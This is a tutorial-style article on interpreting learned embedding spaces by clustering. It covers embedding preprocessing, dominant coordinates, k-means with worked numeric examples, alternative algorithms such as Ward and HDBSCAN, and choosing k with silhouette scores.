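# Interpreting learned embedding spaces by clustering

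## Embeddings, clusters and what can be claimed from them

Clustering is one of the older and simpler ways to find out what a neural network has encoded about its inputs. A neural network consists of layers of numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the outputs suit some task. Between input and output, the network turns each text, image or sound into a list of numbers that is hard for a person to interpret. A clustering algorithm groups lists that lie close together. Someone then looks at the inputs behind each group, works out what they have in common and names the group. Most of the difficulty is in working out what claims the name supports and what those claims are about.

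### What an embedding is

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained network produces for an input. All the embeddings from one network usually have the same length, so each is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the distance between any two can be measured. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a text model from Google. The model takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 24 layers, which produce 768 numbers for each token. It averages the token vectors into one, then applies two linear maps that expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. A one-line message and a full page therefore both produce an embedding of 768 numbers.

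EmbeddingGemma is built to output embeddings. Most networks output something else, such as a class or the next word, so the analyst takes the embedding from an inner layer. The values of a network's inner units on a given input are called activations, and the activations of one layer can serve as an embedding. The choice of layer matters because, in image networks, early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies a classifier that tells real astronomical detections from false ones. It uses the last hidden layer, where patterns relevant to the task are expected to show up strongly.

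A feature is a property of inputs that an embedding encodes, such as a topic, a texture or a part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, uses the word more strictly, for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects what the model does. The looser sense fits clustering better, since a cluster by itself is not evidence of any effect on what the model does.

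Nearby embeddings tend to come from similar inputs because training usually rewards that arrangement, sometimes directly. Text embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together. Leaving out some extra weighting, EmbeddingGemma's main loss for one query is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where $q$ is the embedding of the query, $p$ that of the matching passage, the $p_j$ are all the passages in the same training batch (including $p$), sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is small when $q$ points almost the same way as $p$ and away from the rest. Training on many such pairs pulls matching texts together and pushes the others apart.

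The training pairs therefore determine what "similar" means. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) lists some common sources of pairs, including questions with their answers from Stack Exchange, web page titles with the text below them, and titles of scientific papers with their abstracts. A model trained on the first kind is trained to place a question near its answer, though the two may share few words. Other design choices also affect the distances. EmbeddingGemma has a second loss that spreads embeddings over the whole space, which if anything works against tight clumps, and a third that pulls its embeddings towards those of a larger Google model.

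Networks trained for other tasks also learn to place similar inputs near each other, but less directly. The last layer of a typical classifier can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers have to bring images of the same class onto the same side. A network that predicts the next word has to give similar outputs after words that similar words can follow, and the easiest way is to give those words similar activations. In both cases, the task determines which inputs end up close together. For example, grouping photographs by lighting would do little to help a network classify dog breeds.

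The single coordinates of an embedding are much harder to read than the distances. Part of the reason is algebra. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection of the space, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace every embedding $x$ by $Qx$, and the weights $W$ of the next layer by $WQ^\top$. The next layer then computes

$$WQ^\top Q x = Wx,$$

exactly as before. Every prediction stays the same and so does every distance, while the coordinates can all change. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a result of this kind for its own class of models and concludes that interpretation should not rest on specific coordinate values. Positive words may well have similar embeddings, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) puts it, but it is unlikely that any one dimension stands for positive sentiment.

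In some networks, however, the axes do have a special status. Barez and colleagues point out that where a network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, a rotation would change the computation. Even so, the individual units (neurons) are often hard to describe simply. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that one neuron often responds to a range of apparently unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has coordinates, so the features have to share coordinates. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can arise in other ways.

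Clustering partly avoids the problem of the axes. The usual algorithm, k-means, uses only distances between points and averages of points, and a rotation preserves both. So two networks that differ by a rotation of the embedding space would have different coordinates but the same clusters.

### A procedure applied after training

Clustering of this sort is post hoc, meaning that the analysis begins after the network has finished training. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) call the method in *Cluster Paths* "purely post-hoc" because it leaves the network's parameters unchanged. The alternative is to build the interpretation into the network, as in a concept bottleneck model, which has to pass its decisions through a set of concepts that people chose in advance. Post hoc clustering works on any network whose embeddings an analyst can extract, and it can find groups that nobody thought to specify.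 Its drawback is that the number of groups comes from the analyst, since nothing in the training pushed the network towards a particular number.

Driver and Kroeber introduced cluster analysis in anthropology in 1932. Psychologists took it up later that decade, and from 1943 Raymond Cattell used it to classify personality traits. It is an exploratory technique that proposes groupings for researchers to examine. By the late 1980s researchers were applying it to neural networks. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* applied hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step into a tree, to a network that converts English text into speech sounds. The main division in the hidden activations was between vowels and consonants. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, clustered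 the hidden activations of a network that read strings of symbols. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word in short sentences, froze its weights, ran the text through again and clustered the resulting activations. The tree separated nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, animate from inanimate. These groupings could not have come from the input codes, because every word's code was equally far from every other's.

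Present-day work follows much the same order, usually with k-means in place of the tree:

1. Embed: run the inputs through the trained network and save a vector for each.
2. Group: let k-means divide the vectors into k clusters, each around its centroid, the mean of its members.
3. Choose k: repeat the grouping for several values of k and compare the results, often by silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the next one.
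4. Check: find out whether the same clusters return with another random seed or another sample, and whether data with no groups in it would score as well.
5. Inspect inputs: read or look at examples from each cluster.
6. Compare labels: set the clusters against information that the algorithm never had, such as a class or a source.
7. Name: describe what the members share and the other inputs lack.
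8. Test the name: use it to predict which cluster new inputs will fall into.

The labels in the sixth step can be measurements instead of categories. *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings* (2026) groups speech embeddings by k-means and trains a separate classifier to predict each recording's cluster from acoustic measurements. It then shuffles one family of measurements at a time and records how much the predictions worsen, to find which acoustic properties the clusters correspond to.

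### Three claims a named cluster may support

People use named clusters to support three different claims: that the data contain the named group, that the embedding space separates that group, and that the model uses the distinction in its computation. The same named cluster can be good evidence for one claim and almost none for another.

The claim about the data is the easiest to support. *Provenance Networks* (2025) applies k-means to a late layer's activations on 5,842 images of the handwritten digit 4 and prints the four images nearest to each centroid. The groups show different styles of writing. Readers can confirm from the images alone that the training set contains 4s in these styles, even if the clusters were poorly separated or did not reappear on a second run. The images do not show how many 4s are in each style, since k-means may have put others in the same style in different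 clusters. They also do not show whether the styles are distinct types or parts of a continuum.

An embedding space separates a group if inputs with the property lie together and inputs without it lie elsewhere. Looking inside one cluster cannot establish this. One must also count what lies outside the cluster, check that the boundary is not an accident of one run, and look for other properties that fit the boundary equally well. The last step is easy to forget. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which, nine times out of ten, a cat came with a red patch and a dog with a blue one. They clustered the activations at four layers and followed each image from cluster to cluster. One route held 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch and 4,526 showed dogs. When they gave the patches random colours, the share of images that matched the main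 class of their route fell from 0.96 to 0.54, close to what chance would give with two classes. The activations had separated blue patches from red ones, not dogs from cats, even though most of the images on that route showed dogs.

That experiment also gives some evidence about whether the network uses these groups, because its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% as the groups became less pure. This evidence came from changing the inputs and observing the answers, and could not have come from the clusters alone. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say their clusters offer statistical correlation, not a causal guarantee.

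To show that a network uses some information, researchers need to remove or replace that information and measure the effect on the output, because a network can encode information without using it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network trained to count objects. In its final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count from the vector at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced those vectors with vectors from an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change. They used a trained classifier rather than clusters, but either method shows only that the information is present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that information may be present in a form that later layers cannot use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that in earlier removal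 tests, how easily a property could be read from the activations did not reliably track its importance to the task.

A model can also use information that a classifier recovers poorly from its embeddings. In the middle layers of the counting network, the classifier predicted the count poorly, but moving one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. So the absence of a cluster is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a distinction.

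### Whose embedding space it is

The claims that clusters can support depend on where the embeddings came from. If a company passes its chatbot's conversations through EmbeddingGemma and clusters the resulting embeddings, the clusters describe the conversations as EmbeddingGemma arranges them. They contain no evidence about the chatbot's inner workings, because the calculation didn't use the chatbot's activations. Feldhus and Kopf describe tools of this type as giving a thematic summary of the texts, which is often all people want from them.

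Clustering a model's own activations is a different task. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) groups the vectors that the language model BERT produces for words in context into 1,000 clusters per layer, which people then label by hand. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) has the same aim but uses a learned set of reference vectors to handle larger collections. The model can affect which clusters appear, even when the text is the same. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fitted a mixture model, initialized with k-means, to activations from two language models on the same text. Activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B clustered mainly by token type, while those from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B clustered more by meaning.

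Even clusters in a model's own activations can reflect the data rather than what the model learned. Elman averaged each word's activations over all the contexts in which it appeared, then clustered the averages into a tree. Tony Plate pointed out that this was risky because the hidden units depended heavily on the preceding words. Words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman reported the objection in a footnote and suggested clustering the individual occurrences to check whether each word's occurrences lie closer to one another than to those of other words.

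## Preparing the embeddings and running k-means

Plate objected to Elman's choice to average each word's activations before clustering. Every analyst has to make similar choices about what a point represents, which layer it comes from and how to scale its coordinates. Any of these can change the clusters as much as the choice of algorithm.

### What each point represents

A point can represent a token, a sentence, a segment of an image or a whole document. K-means puts each point in exactly one cluster, so a newspaper page about both football and tax law goes into a single cluster if the analyst embeds it whole, but its sentences could go into different ones if embedded separately. With smaller units, however, a few long documents can shape the clusters, because a document of 5,000 tokens supplies a hundred times as many token vectors as one of 50. The analyst can embed an image segment by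 cropping it and treating it as a separate picture, or by averaging the vectors at the positions it covers. The averaged vectors still reflect the segment's surroundings, because most networks mix information between positions.

Clustering can also have more than one stage. In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) wanted clusters that correspond to meanings. For example, "trial" has one meaning in a courtroom and another in "a trial of skill", where it is close to "test". They first clustered the occurrences of each noun separately, then averaged each cluster and clustered the averages across all nouns. On 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, this matched the meanings listed in the dictionary WordNet better than either clustering all the occurrences at once or stopping after the first stage.

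### Layer and pooling

The last layer, which many analysts use by default, is often not the best one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested three language models on MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings, and found that some intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the last one on nearly every task. For MTEB's clustering tasks, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores rose unevenly with depth and were usually highest in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. The best layer also varies among models that process video. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) grouped clips of human actions and scored the groups by V-measure, which measures agreement with known classes on a scale from 0 to 1. Layer 13 of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.17 higher than its last layer, while Qwen3-VL did best at its last.

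There seems to be no general rule, so it makes sense to try several layers. But these scores all measure agreement with classes that people chose, so someone who wants to know what a particular layer encodes should cluster that layer, whatever its score.

Clustering sentences or documents also requires pooling, a rule for combining each text's token vectors into one. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 rules. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares the three most common. Mean pooling averages all the tokens, which dilutes anything that appears in only a few. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, which in most current language models is the only one that can contain information from the whole text. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, so it keeps brief signals but is sensitive to outliers.

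Mean pooling is a sensible default for clustering. Schechter Vera and colleagues compared pooling rules for EmbeddingGemma and got their best results with it. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) tested two small language models on 21 clustering datasets without further training, and mean pooling beat last-token pooling by about 12%. The main exception is when the prompt asks the model to sum up a text in one word. The last token then has to condense the text's meaning, and last-token pooling did better in *ReverseEOL* (2026).

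### How a few coordinates can decide the clusters

K-means compares points by squared distance, which is a sum over coordinates. For two inputs drawn at random, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of coordinate $i$. A coordinate's share of the average squared distance is therefore its share of the total variance. Suppose that one coordinate out of 768 has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That one coordinate supplies 900 of the 1,667 units of variance, or 54%. With k=2, the algorithm would simply cut the data into high and low values of it.

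Real networks do have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models and found that one to five coordinates often dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In the last layer of one model, XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. They also removed the most variable coordinates and checked how well the new distances matched the original ones. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing one coordinate changed almost nothing ($r^2$ = 0.99), but removing three left almost no resemblance ($r^2$ = 0.002).

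These coordinates mostly reflected position and punctuation. In most layers of GPT-2, the first tokens of any two texts had a cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with an average of 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Clustering these embeddings may do little more than separate first tokens from the rest.

Newer models have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found "massive activations" in 20 of 24 versions of recent open models. These are single values that exceed 100 and are more than 1,000 times the median for their token. The largest value in one version of Gemma 3 was about 700,000, while some Qwen3.5 models peaked in the hundreds. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values sit in a few coordinates at a single token position and hardly change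 between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the whole vector at that position keeps nearly the same direction and length.

Mean pooling turns a token's constant value into a measure of text length. If one token always has the value 10,000 in some coordinate, it adds 200 to that coordinate's average in a 50-token text and 100 in a 100-token text. K-means could then group texts by length, regardless of their content. Leaving that token out of the average avoids this.

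The role of these coordinates in the model is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and the predictions barely changed. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work in which removing massive activations made models worse, and describes these activations as biases that steer attention. The coordinates may well help the model but still be useless for grouping inputs by content.

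### A direction shared by all embeddings

A related problem is that all the embeddings from one model may point in roughly the same direction. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each embedding had length 1, as in most text embedding models. If the embeddings had pointed in all directions equally, their average would have been near zero. The average had length 0.85 for one popular model and 0.19 for another.

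A nonzero mean does not by itself affect how k-means clusters the embeddings, because centring them (subtracting the mean from each one) leaves every distance the same. But the mean does affect the size of the error. For vectors of length 1 with a mean of length $m$, the average squared distance from the mean is $1-m^2$, which is 0.28 for the first model and 0.96 for the second. So the raw k-means errors of two models are not comparable.

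If inputs differ in how far they lie along the shared direction, that difference can determine the clusters. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. Under DeBERTa, a language model never trained to compare sentences, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Longer comments lay closer to the shared direction. Clustering such embeddings could easily separate short texts from long ones, even if the resulting groups also happen to differ in topic.

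Analysts often centre the embeddings and then rescale them to length 1. Centring preserves the distances between embeddings, but rescaling changes them and can distort the results. Liu and Shu applied both steps to stories from an experiment in which writers who saw an idea from an AI wrote stories more like one another's. Afterwards, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the others under all three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories lay close to the average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling these to length 1 mostly magnified noise. In clustering, the same rescaling could scatter the most typical inputs across several groups.

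Ren and colleagues found small benefits from a milder version, which removes only the component along the average direction and then rescales. Classification clearly improved for 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened for none. But they had deliberately added models with long average vectors, so that count probably overstates how often the method helps.

### How to detect the problem

The most direct check is to compute each coordinate's share of the total variance, then do the same for the principal components. Principal components are perpendicular axes chosen so that the first captures as much variance as possible, the second captures as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. In Liu and Shu's data, the first component held 32% of the variance under DeBERTa, compared with 3–4% under two models trained to compare sentences. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with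 very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components could hold 50–90% of the variance.

If a few coordinates stand out, the analyst can drop them, cluster again and check whether the same groups appear. GPT-2's layer 9 is a reason to drop several at once. Comparing the clusters with text length and token position also helps, and both are easy to record.

Many papers report the average cosine between random pairs instead, but the variance is a better guide for k-means. Liu and Shu found an average cosine of 0.92 for DeBERTa and 0.11 for the better of the two sentence models, and a value as high as 0.92 is certainly a warning. But Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a coordinate with a large, constant value raises every cosine without affecting which pairs are closest. The average cosine can also be low when a coordinate that averages zero varies enough to dominate the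 comparisons.

A low cosine after centring is even weaker evidence that the problem has gone. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average cosine between k-means centroids in a language model fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after centring. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that something like this drop must happen, because the average cosine between $K$ centred vectors of equal length is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged.

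### Scaling, unit length and fewer dimensions

The simplest remedy for dominant coordinates is to standardize, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by checking how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings, and standardizing worked best overall. Earlier studies had found that the last layers matched human judgement poorly, but after standardizing, those layers matched it about as well as the middle layers did, or better. It is therefore best to choose the scaling before comparing layers.

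Whitening goes further by rotating the data onto its principal components and giving every component the same variance. Evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that it lowered average benchmark scores for all five models they tried, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In *K-CLUE* (2026), which clusters images of cells to find those that carry the protein Ki67, whitening raised the F1 score for those cells (which combines missed cells and false alarms) from 50% to 94% with one image model but hardly changed it with another. The two papers' results may differ largely because Ren and colleagues whitened every component, while *K-CLUE* first discarded all but the largest components, which together held 90% of the variance. Whitening every component gives directions with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as those with the most.

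Dropping components without whitening mainly saves time. It changes distances little, because the discarded components contributed little to them. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) judged k-means clusters of text by how similar their texts were in difficulty for a language model. Keeping more components gave better clusters, and principal components worked better than random projections. Dropping components does not reduce the influence of a dominant direction, because that direction is the first component kept.

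The last choice is whether to rescale every vector to length 1. For such vectors, distance and cosine carry the same information:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(x,y)$$

Spherical k-means assigns each point to the centroid with the highest cosine similarity and rescales the centroids to length 1 after every update. Ordinary k-means on unit vectors is similar but not identical, because a loose cluster has a shorter centroid than a tight one, which shifts the boundary between them. Rescaling embeddings to length 1 makes sense when their length is irrelevant, as it often is for text, but it discards any information that the length held. The analyst should use the same measure to cluster the data and to assign new inputs. The k-means baseline in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* assigns new tokens by cosine, so a token could end up in a different cluster than it would under Euclidean distance.

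### The k-means algorithm

K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest error, where the error is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centroids:

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $\mu_j$ its centroid. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every data set. Instead, nearly everyone uses a procedure that Stuart Lloyd worked out at Bell Labs in 1957. It begins with k provisional centroids and alternates two steps:

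1. Assignment: put each point in the cluster with the nearest centroid.
2. Update: move each centroid to the mean of the points in its cluster.

K-means stops when no point changes cluster. This example uses the points 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24, with k=2 and deliberately poor starting centroids at 0 and 1. Each row below gives the centroids, the clusters they produce and the error measured from those centroids.

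| Centroids | Clusters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | {0} and {1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23, 24} | 1,787 |
| 0 and 13.7 | {0, 1, 3, 4} and {20, 21, 23, 24} | 310.6 |
| 2 and 22 | unchanged | 20 |

The error falls at every stage, and this is always so until the algorithm stops. Moving a point to a nearer centroid reduces its squared distance. The update cannot raise the error either, because for $n$ points with mean $\mu$ and any other location $c$,

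$$\sum_x\lVert x-c\rVert^2=\sum_x\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2+n\lVert c-\mu\rVert^2$$

so the mean is the best place for a centroid. There are only finitely many ways to divide the points, so the algorithm has to stop somewhere.

K-means can stop before it reaches the best grouping. For the points 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24, with k=4 and starting centroids 0, 1, 3 and 4, the first assignment gives the last centroid every point from 4 upwards, and the update moves it to 18.4. The point 4 then joins 3, and the algorithm stops at {0}, {1}, {3, 4} and {20, 21, 23, 24}, with an error of 10.5. The best grouping is {0, 1}, {3, 4}, {20, 21} and {23, 24}, with an error of 2. To reach it, one of the three lower centroids would have to cross the gap between 4 and 20, but every point above the gap is closer to the centroid at 22 than to any of them. The result is a local optimum, because neither reassigning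 the points nor updating the centroids can reduce the error further.

The standard way to avoid a bad result is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the run with the lowest error. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight points as starting centroids. The 36 that put two on each side of the gap all lead to the best grouping, and the other 34 all stop at an error of 10.5. One random start succeeds about half the time, and ten random starts would all fail less than once in a thousand tries.

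With dozens of clusters, a random start is much less likely to put the right number of centroids in every region. K-means++, which David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed in 2007, spreads the starting centroids out. It picks the first at random from the data, then picks each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first pick in the example is 0, the second falls on the far side of the gap with probability 1,946/1,972, or 98.7%. If the first three are 0, 20 and 4, the fourth falls in the upper group with probability 26/28, and the algorithm then reaches the best grouping. The expected error is at most a constant multiple of $\log k$ times the lowest possible error, whereas plain random starts have no such limit.

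Most analysts combine k-means++ with several starts. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), for instance, whitens 256 principal components and runs mini-batch k-means with 40 clusters and five starts. This faster variant of k-means updates the centroids from small random samples. Differences between runs are also evidence of how stable the clusters are.

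None of this helps choose k. The lowest error falls from 20 to 2 as k goes from 2 to 4, and would reach zero with eight clusters of one point each. The silhouette score is highest with two clusters here.

### What k-means assumes

K-means works best on round groups of similar spread. The boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centroids, however wide either group is. If one group is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a tight one sits at 12, their means are 5 and 12, so the boundary falls at 8.5 and k-means assigns the wide group's points above 8.5 to the tight group's cluster. K-means also tends to split long or curved groups into pieces.

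It also has trouble with groups of very different sizes. Separating two groups of $n_a$ and $n_b$ points, whose means are a distance $D$ apart, lowers the error by

$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,D^2$$

Suppose that 10 unusual inputs lie 5 units from the centre of a normally distributed group of 10,000, whose standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Giving the unusual inputs their own cluster reduces the sum of squared distances to cluster centres by about 250. Splitting the large group in half reduces it by about 6,400, even though the two halves don't differ meaningfully. With only one extra cluster available, k-means therefore favours splitting the large group.

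In language, a few words are very common and most are rare, so clusters that represent words should vary widely in size. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) grouped stretches of speech into words without transcripts, in three languages. K-means tended to produce clusters of similar size, and methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered the set of words better.

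Finally, k-means puts every text in exactly one cluster, even if the text belongs to two topics or to none. Outliers can also pull a centroid towards them, because a point's error grows with the square of its distance from the centroid.

### Other clustering algorithms

*A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) points out that there is no agreed definition of a cluster. The best algorithm therefore depends on what the analyst is looking for. The main alternatives to k-means are agglomerative clustering, usually with Ward's criterion, and density methods such as HDBSCAN.

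| | K-means | Ward | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups it favours | Round, similar spread | Compact, nested | Any shape, denser than their surroundings |
| Main setting | k | Where to cut the tree | Smallest cluster size |
| Memory as data grow | In proportion to the number of points | Usually with its square | Between the two, depending on the method |
| Outliers | Assigned to the nearest centroid | Merged sooner or later | Left out as noise |

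Agglomerative clustering, the method behind the NETtalk tree, starts with each point in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Under Ward's criterion, each step makes the merger that raises the k-means error least, and the formula above gives the increase. On the eight points, the first four mergers form the pairs, the best grouping for k=4, and raise the error by 0.5 each. The next two add 9 each and give the best grouping for k=2, and the last adds 800. A single run gives a grouping for every k and needs no random start. On larger data sets the groupings are not always optimal, because the method never undoes a merger.

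*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* used agglomerative clustering, and *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) applied it to words with Ward's criterion. The main limit of agglomerative clustering is memory. A table of the distances between all pairs of 200,000 points has 20 billion entries, which take up 160 GB at eight bytes each. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* measured 229 GB for agglomerative clustering of 200,000 tokens, and larger runs failed. K-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes using 17.5 GB, while agglomerative clustering needed 3.5 hours for 100,000. The k-means memory figure is for graphics memory and the agglomerative one is for ordinary memory, but the gap is too large for that difference to matter much.

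HDBSCAN finds regions where points are crowded together. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its nearest neighbours, then gradually raises the density it requires, which makes groups shrink and split. It keeps the groups that last over a wide range of densities and treats all other points as noise. The analyst doesn't have to choose k, but the smallest allowed cluster size strongly affects the number of clusters. Density is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions because points tend to be about equally far from one another, so people usually reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions first, though this can distort the groups.

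Some evidence suggests that a density method can come close to k-means without being given k. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) grouped documents by type and compared the groups with the true types using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. With mean pooling, k-means scored 0.71 when given the right number of types, and DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN with a single density threshold, scored 0.69. When the embeddings came from a special first token instead, k-means fell to 0.55 and DBSCAN to 0.47, so the pooling mattered more than the algorithm.

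K-means is the practical choice for a large collection in which every input must be assigned to a cluster. Ward's method is better for up to tens of thousands of points, particularly if the analyst wants broad groups that divide into narrower ones. HDBSCAN suits collections in which many inputs belong to no group, or in which a few small, dense groups matter more than the rest.

A Gaussian mixture model relaxes the assumptions of k-means by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster, with its own size and spread, and giving each point a probability of belonging to each cluster. This requires estimating many more quantities, since describing the full shape of one cluster in 768 dimensions takes 295,296 variances and covariances. For large collections that need a hierarchy, an analyst can run k-means with a few thousand clusters and then merge their centroids by Ward's criterion, weighting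 each centroid by the number of points in its cluster.

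## Choosing the number of clusters with silhouette scores

Minimizing the k-means error does not show how many clusters to use, because the error keeps falling as k grows. The silhouette score, by contrast, can peak at a particular k. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed it because clustering algorithms return k groups for any data, and users had few ways to tell real groups from artificial ones. Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, review later comparisons and conclude that it generally does well against similar measures. It also has some systematic biases, several of which matter for embeddings.

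### How the score works

Take a point $i$ that shares its cluster with at least one other point. Let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster. For every other cluster, compute the average distance from $i$ to all the members, and let $b(i)$ be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette value of the point is

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

When $a(i)$ is smaller than $b(i)$, $s(i)$ equals $1-a(i)/b(i)$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two distances. A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value near 0 means it is about equally far from two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer, on average, to another cluster than to its own. A point alone in its cluster has no $a(i)$, so Rousseeuw sets its value to 0, a choice he calls arbitrary but neutral. The silhouette score of a grouping is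 the average of $s(i)$ over all points.

K-means assigns each point to the nearest centroid, while the silhouette score uses average distances to the members of each cluster, so a point can be closest to its own centroid and still have a negative silhouette value. Suppose that one cluster contains 0, 4 and 8 and the other contains thirty points at 13. The point 8 is 4 away from its own centroid and 5 away from the other, so k-means keeps it in its cluster. But its average distance to 0 and 4 is 6, which gives it a silhouette value of (5 − 6)/6, or −0.17. Negative values can therefore appear at the edge of a wide cluster even when k-means has found the grouping with the lowest error.

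To choose k, the analyst usually goes through four steps:

1. Run k-means for every k in some range, such as 2 to 20, with several random starts for each.
2. Compute the silhouette score of each grouping.
3. Take the k with the highest score and note any others that come close.
4. Look at the individual silhouette values for those groupings, cluster by cluster.

Computing the score requires the distance between every pair of points, or 7.2 billion distances for 120,000 embeddings. Most people compute it on a random sample, preferably the same one for every k. Rousseeuw suggested replacing the average distances with distances to centroids, which takes far less calculation.

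Silhouette scores depend on the distance measure, so a score reported without it is hard to interpret. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, and squaring shrinks the ratio $a/b$ when it is below 1. If $a/b$ is 0.9 with Euclidean distance, the silhouette value is 0.10, but with cosine distance it is about 0.19.

The silhouette formula doesn't depend on k-means, so an analyst can also use the score to compare different algorithms on the same embeddings. *Clustering with the Average Silhouette Width* (Batool and Hennig, 2019) proposes two algorithms that search directly for the grouping with the highest score.

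### A worked example

The points 0, 1, 3, 4, 20, 21, 23 and 24 form two groups of four, each of which consists of two pairs. With k=2, the point 4 has an average distance of 2.67 to the rest of its cluster and 18 to the other one, so its value is 1 − 2.67/18, or 0.85. With k=4, its only companion is 3, at a distance of 1, and the nearest other cluster is {0, 1}, at an average distance of 3.5. Its value falls to 0.71. Doing the same for all eight points gives these scores:

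| k | Best k-means grouping | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {0, 1, 3, 4}, {20, 21, 23, 24} | 0.88 |
| 3 | {0, 1}, {3, 4}, {20, 21, 23, 24} | 0.77 |
| 4 | {0, 1}, {3, 4}, {20, 21}, {23, 24} | 0.66 |
| 5 | As for k=4, with one pair split | 0.47 |

The silhouette score is highest at k=2. It would not help someone find the four pairs, since even the lopsided grouping at k=3 scores higher than the four pairs.

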